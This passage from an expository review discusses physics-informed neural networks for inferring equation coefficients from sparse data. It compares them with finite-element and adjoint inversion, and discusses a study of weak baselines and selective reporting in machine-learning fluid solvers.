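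The network also recovered the pressure pattern without any pressure data. Only the slopes of p appear in the equations, so the data cannot determine its absolute level, just as they could not determine the constant in a learned Hamiltonian. The network returned a function ψ, from which the researchers computed u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x. This makes ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y always zero, so the predicted flow conserves mass exactly, while the loss only penalizes violations of the Navier–Stokes equations.

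The coefficients are easy to interpret because the equation defines them, but the network's weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other network. A coefficient's meaning also depends on the equation being complete, since a missing effect could shift its value, as the weak spring shifted the pendulum's frequency. Raissi and colleagues could not encounter this problem because their data came from a simulation of the same equations.

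They did vary the amount of data on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in one dimension. Without noise, the error in the viscosity fell from 13.9% with 500 points to 3.7% with 1,000 and 0.47% with 2,000. With noise, the pattern was erratic. At 500 points, the error was only 0.48% with 1% noise, compared with 13.9% without. Noise can hardly have caused this improvement, which suggests that results differ widely between runs. The experiment shows how few measurements can suffice, but it doesn't compare the method with any other.

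*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Joint Source and Parameter Estimation in Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2025) used even sparser measurements: noisy time series from only 4 locations in a simulated flow. It trained a PINN on them to estimate the flow velocities, the diffusion coefficient and the source of the substance that the flow carried. The recovered field and source were acceptable at several noise levels.

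### Comparison with standard inversion

Long before PINNs, engineers inferred coefficients from measurements by guessing a value, solving the equation with a standard solver, comparing the result with the measurements and improving the guess. The equation holds for every guess, up to the solver's own error, so the method cannot match the measurements by violating the equation. When there are many unknowns, the adjoint method keeps the computation manageable by finding the derivatives of the mismatch with respect to all of them in one backward sweep through the simulation.

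*Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems* (Jekic, Natsaridou et al., 2025) compared PINNs with a fairly basic version of this approach, which combined the finite element method, a general-purpose way to solve differential equations on a mesh, with an off-the-shelf optimiser. Both methods estimated a fluid's viscosity from noisy velocities. On a two-dimensional swirling flow with strong noise, the finite element approach predicted the velocities with a root-mean-square error of 0.0013, compared with 0.01 for the best PINN variant.

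The PINNs' estimates of the viscosity were consistently biased, and the bias eventually left the network stuck in a poor solution. A common scheme for balancing the loss terms made matters worse on harder problems, because the physics loss grew very large and no longer corrected the noise. However, the PINNs took less expertise to set up, and their relative performance improved as the problems became more demanding. Jekic and colleagues tested only problems with one or a few unknown numbers, and most of their noise levels for Burgers' equation were far higher than is normal in a laboratory.

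The ranking can change when the unknown is a whole function. *Adjoint Method versus Physics-Informed Neural Networks in PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems* (Zhang, Alla and Karniadakis, 2026) compared PINNs with the adjoint method on four problems, using the same equations, measurements and, where possible, the same optimiser and numerical precision. The adjoint method was preferable when the unknown was a set of values on a grid, such as how easily water passes through each patch of ground. PINNs were preferable when a neural network represented the unknown, for example a reaction rate that depends on concentration in an unknown way. With such a network, the adjoint method's optimisation requires a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned.

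When a flow changes over time, the adjoint method has to store or recompute the full history of the simulation, which can account for most of the computing resources it uses. PINNs gave satisfactory but less accurate answers faster in these cases. Zhang and colleagues then used the PINN's answer as the starting guess for the adjoint method, which reached its usual accuracy with about half the computation. Karniadakis co-wrote both this comparison and the 2017 paper that introduced PINNs, but the comparison does not uniformly favour them. In a smaller test, *Adjoint-based Inversion for the Diffusion Coefficient in Marine Lake Models* (2026) found that both approaches reconstructed a two-peaked diffusion coefficient well.

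### Weak baselines

The evidence is less favourable for forward problems. Jekic and colleagues cite a case in which a PINN took 32 hours to match the accuracy that a standard solver reached in under 20 seconds. But enormous speed-ups are claimed for many other learned solvers, which train on simulation output and then predict new cases quickly.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 articles claiming that machine learning outperformed a standard numerical method on fluid-related equations. They judged that 60 of these (79%) had used a weak baseline. They considered a comparison fair only if the methods were compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method was efficient for that equation.

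Breaking the equal-accuracy rule can make a network seem faster than a solver when it is slower. Suppose the error of a solver for a two-dimensional flow falls fourfold each time the grid spacing is halved. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of grid cells and usually doubles the number of time steps, so the solver does eight times as much computation. If a network's error is 16 times that of the solver that generated its training data, the solver could match the network's accuracy with a grid spacing four times larger, and would run 64 times faster. A network that is 50 times faster than the original solver is then slower than the solver on the coarser grid.

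McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method outperformed the learned solver. One learned solver reported to be about 1,000 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower, and another's speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7 times. They focused on highly cited articles and simple geometries, so the ten cases are not a random sample.

The figure of 60 out of 76 covers only claims about speed or the amount of computation on forward problems. McGreivy and Hakim excluded PINNs because researchers already know that standard solvers outperform them on such problems. The figure also excludes inverse problems, so it is not direct evidence about inferring coefficients from sparse data, although McGreivy and Hakim remark that PINNs do not appear to beat grid-based alternatives there either. Nor does it cover claims about needing fewer labels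 or about interpretable variables.

The review also excluded solid mechanics, but the equal-accuracy rule applies there too. To find out how much of the composite network's speed-up would remain under that rule, a researcher would compare the network with the coarsest mesh that gives the same error.

PINNs do appear in the review's analysis of selective reporting. McGreivy and Hakim drew a random sample of 60 articles that used PINNs on fluid problems. Only 7 compared the method's efficiency with that of standard solvers, and 5 of these did so in the abstract. Among the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 61 mentioned it in the abstract. Researchers seldom publish unfavourable comparisons, so the lack of a standard solver in a PINN paper does not imply that the two are about equally fast.
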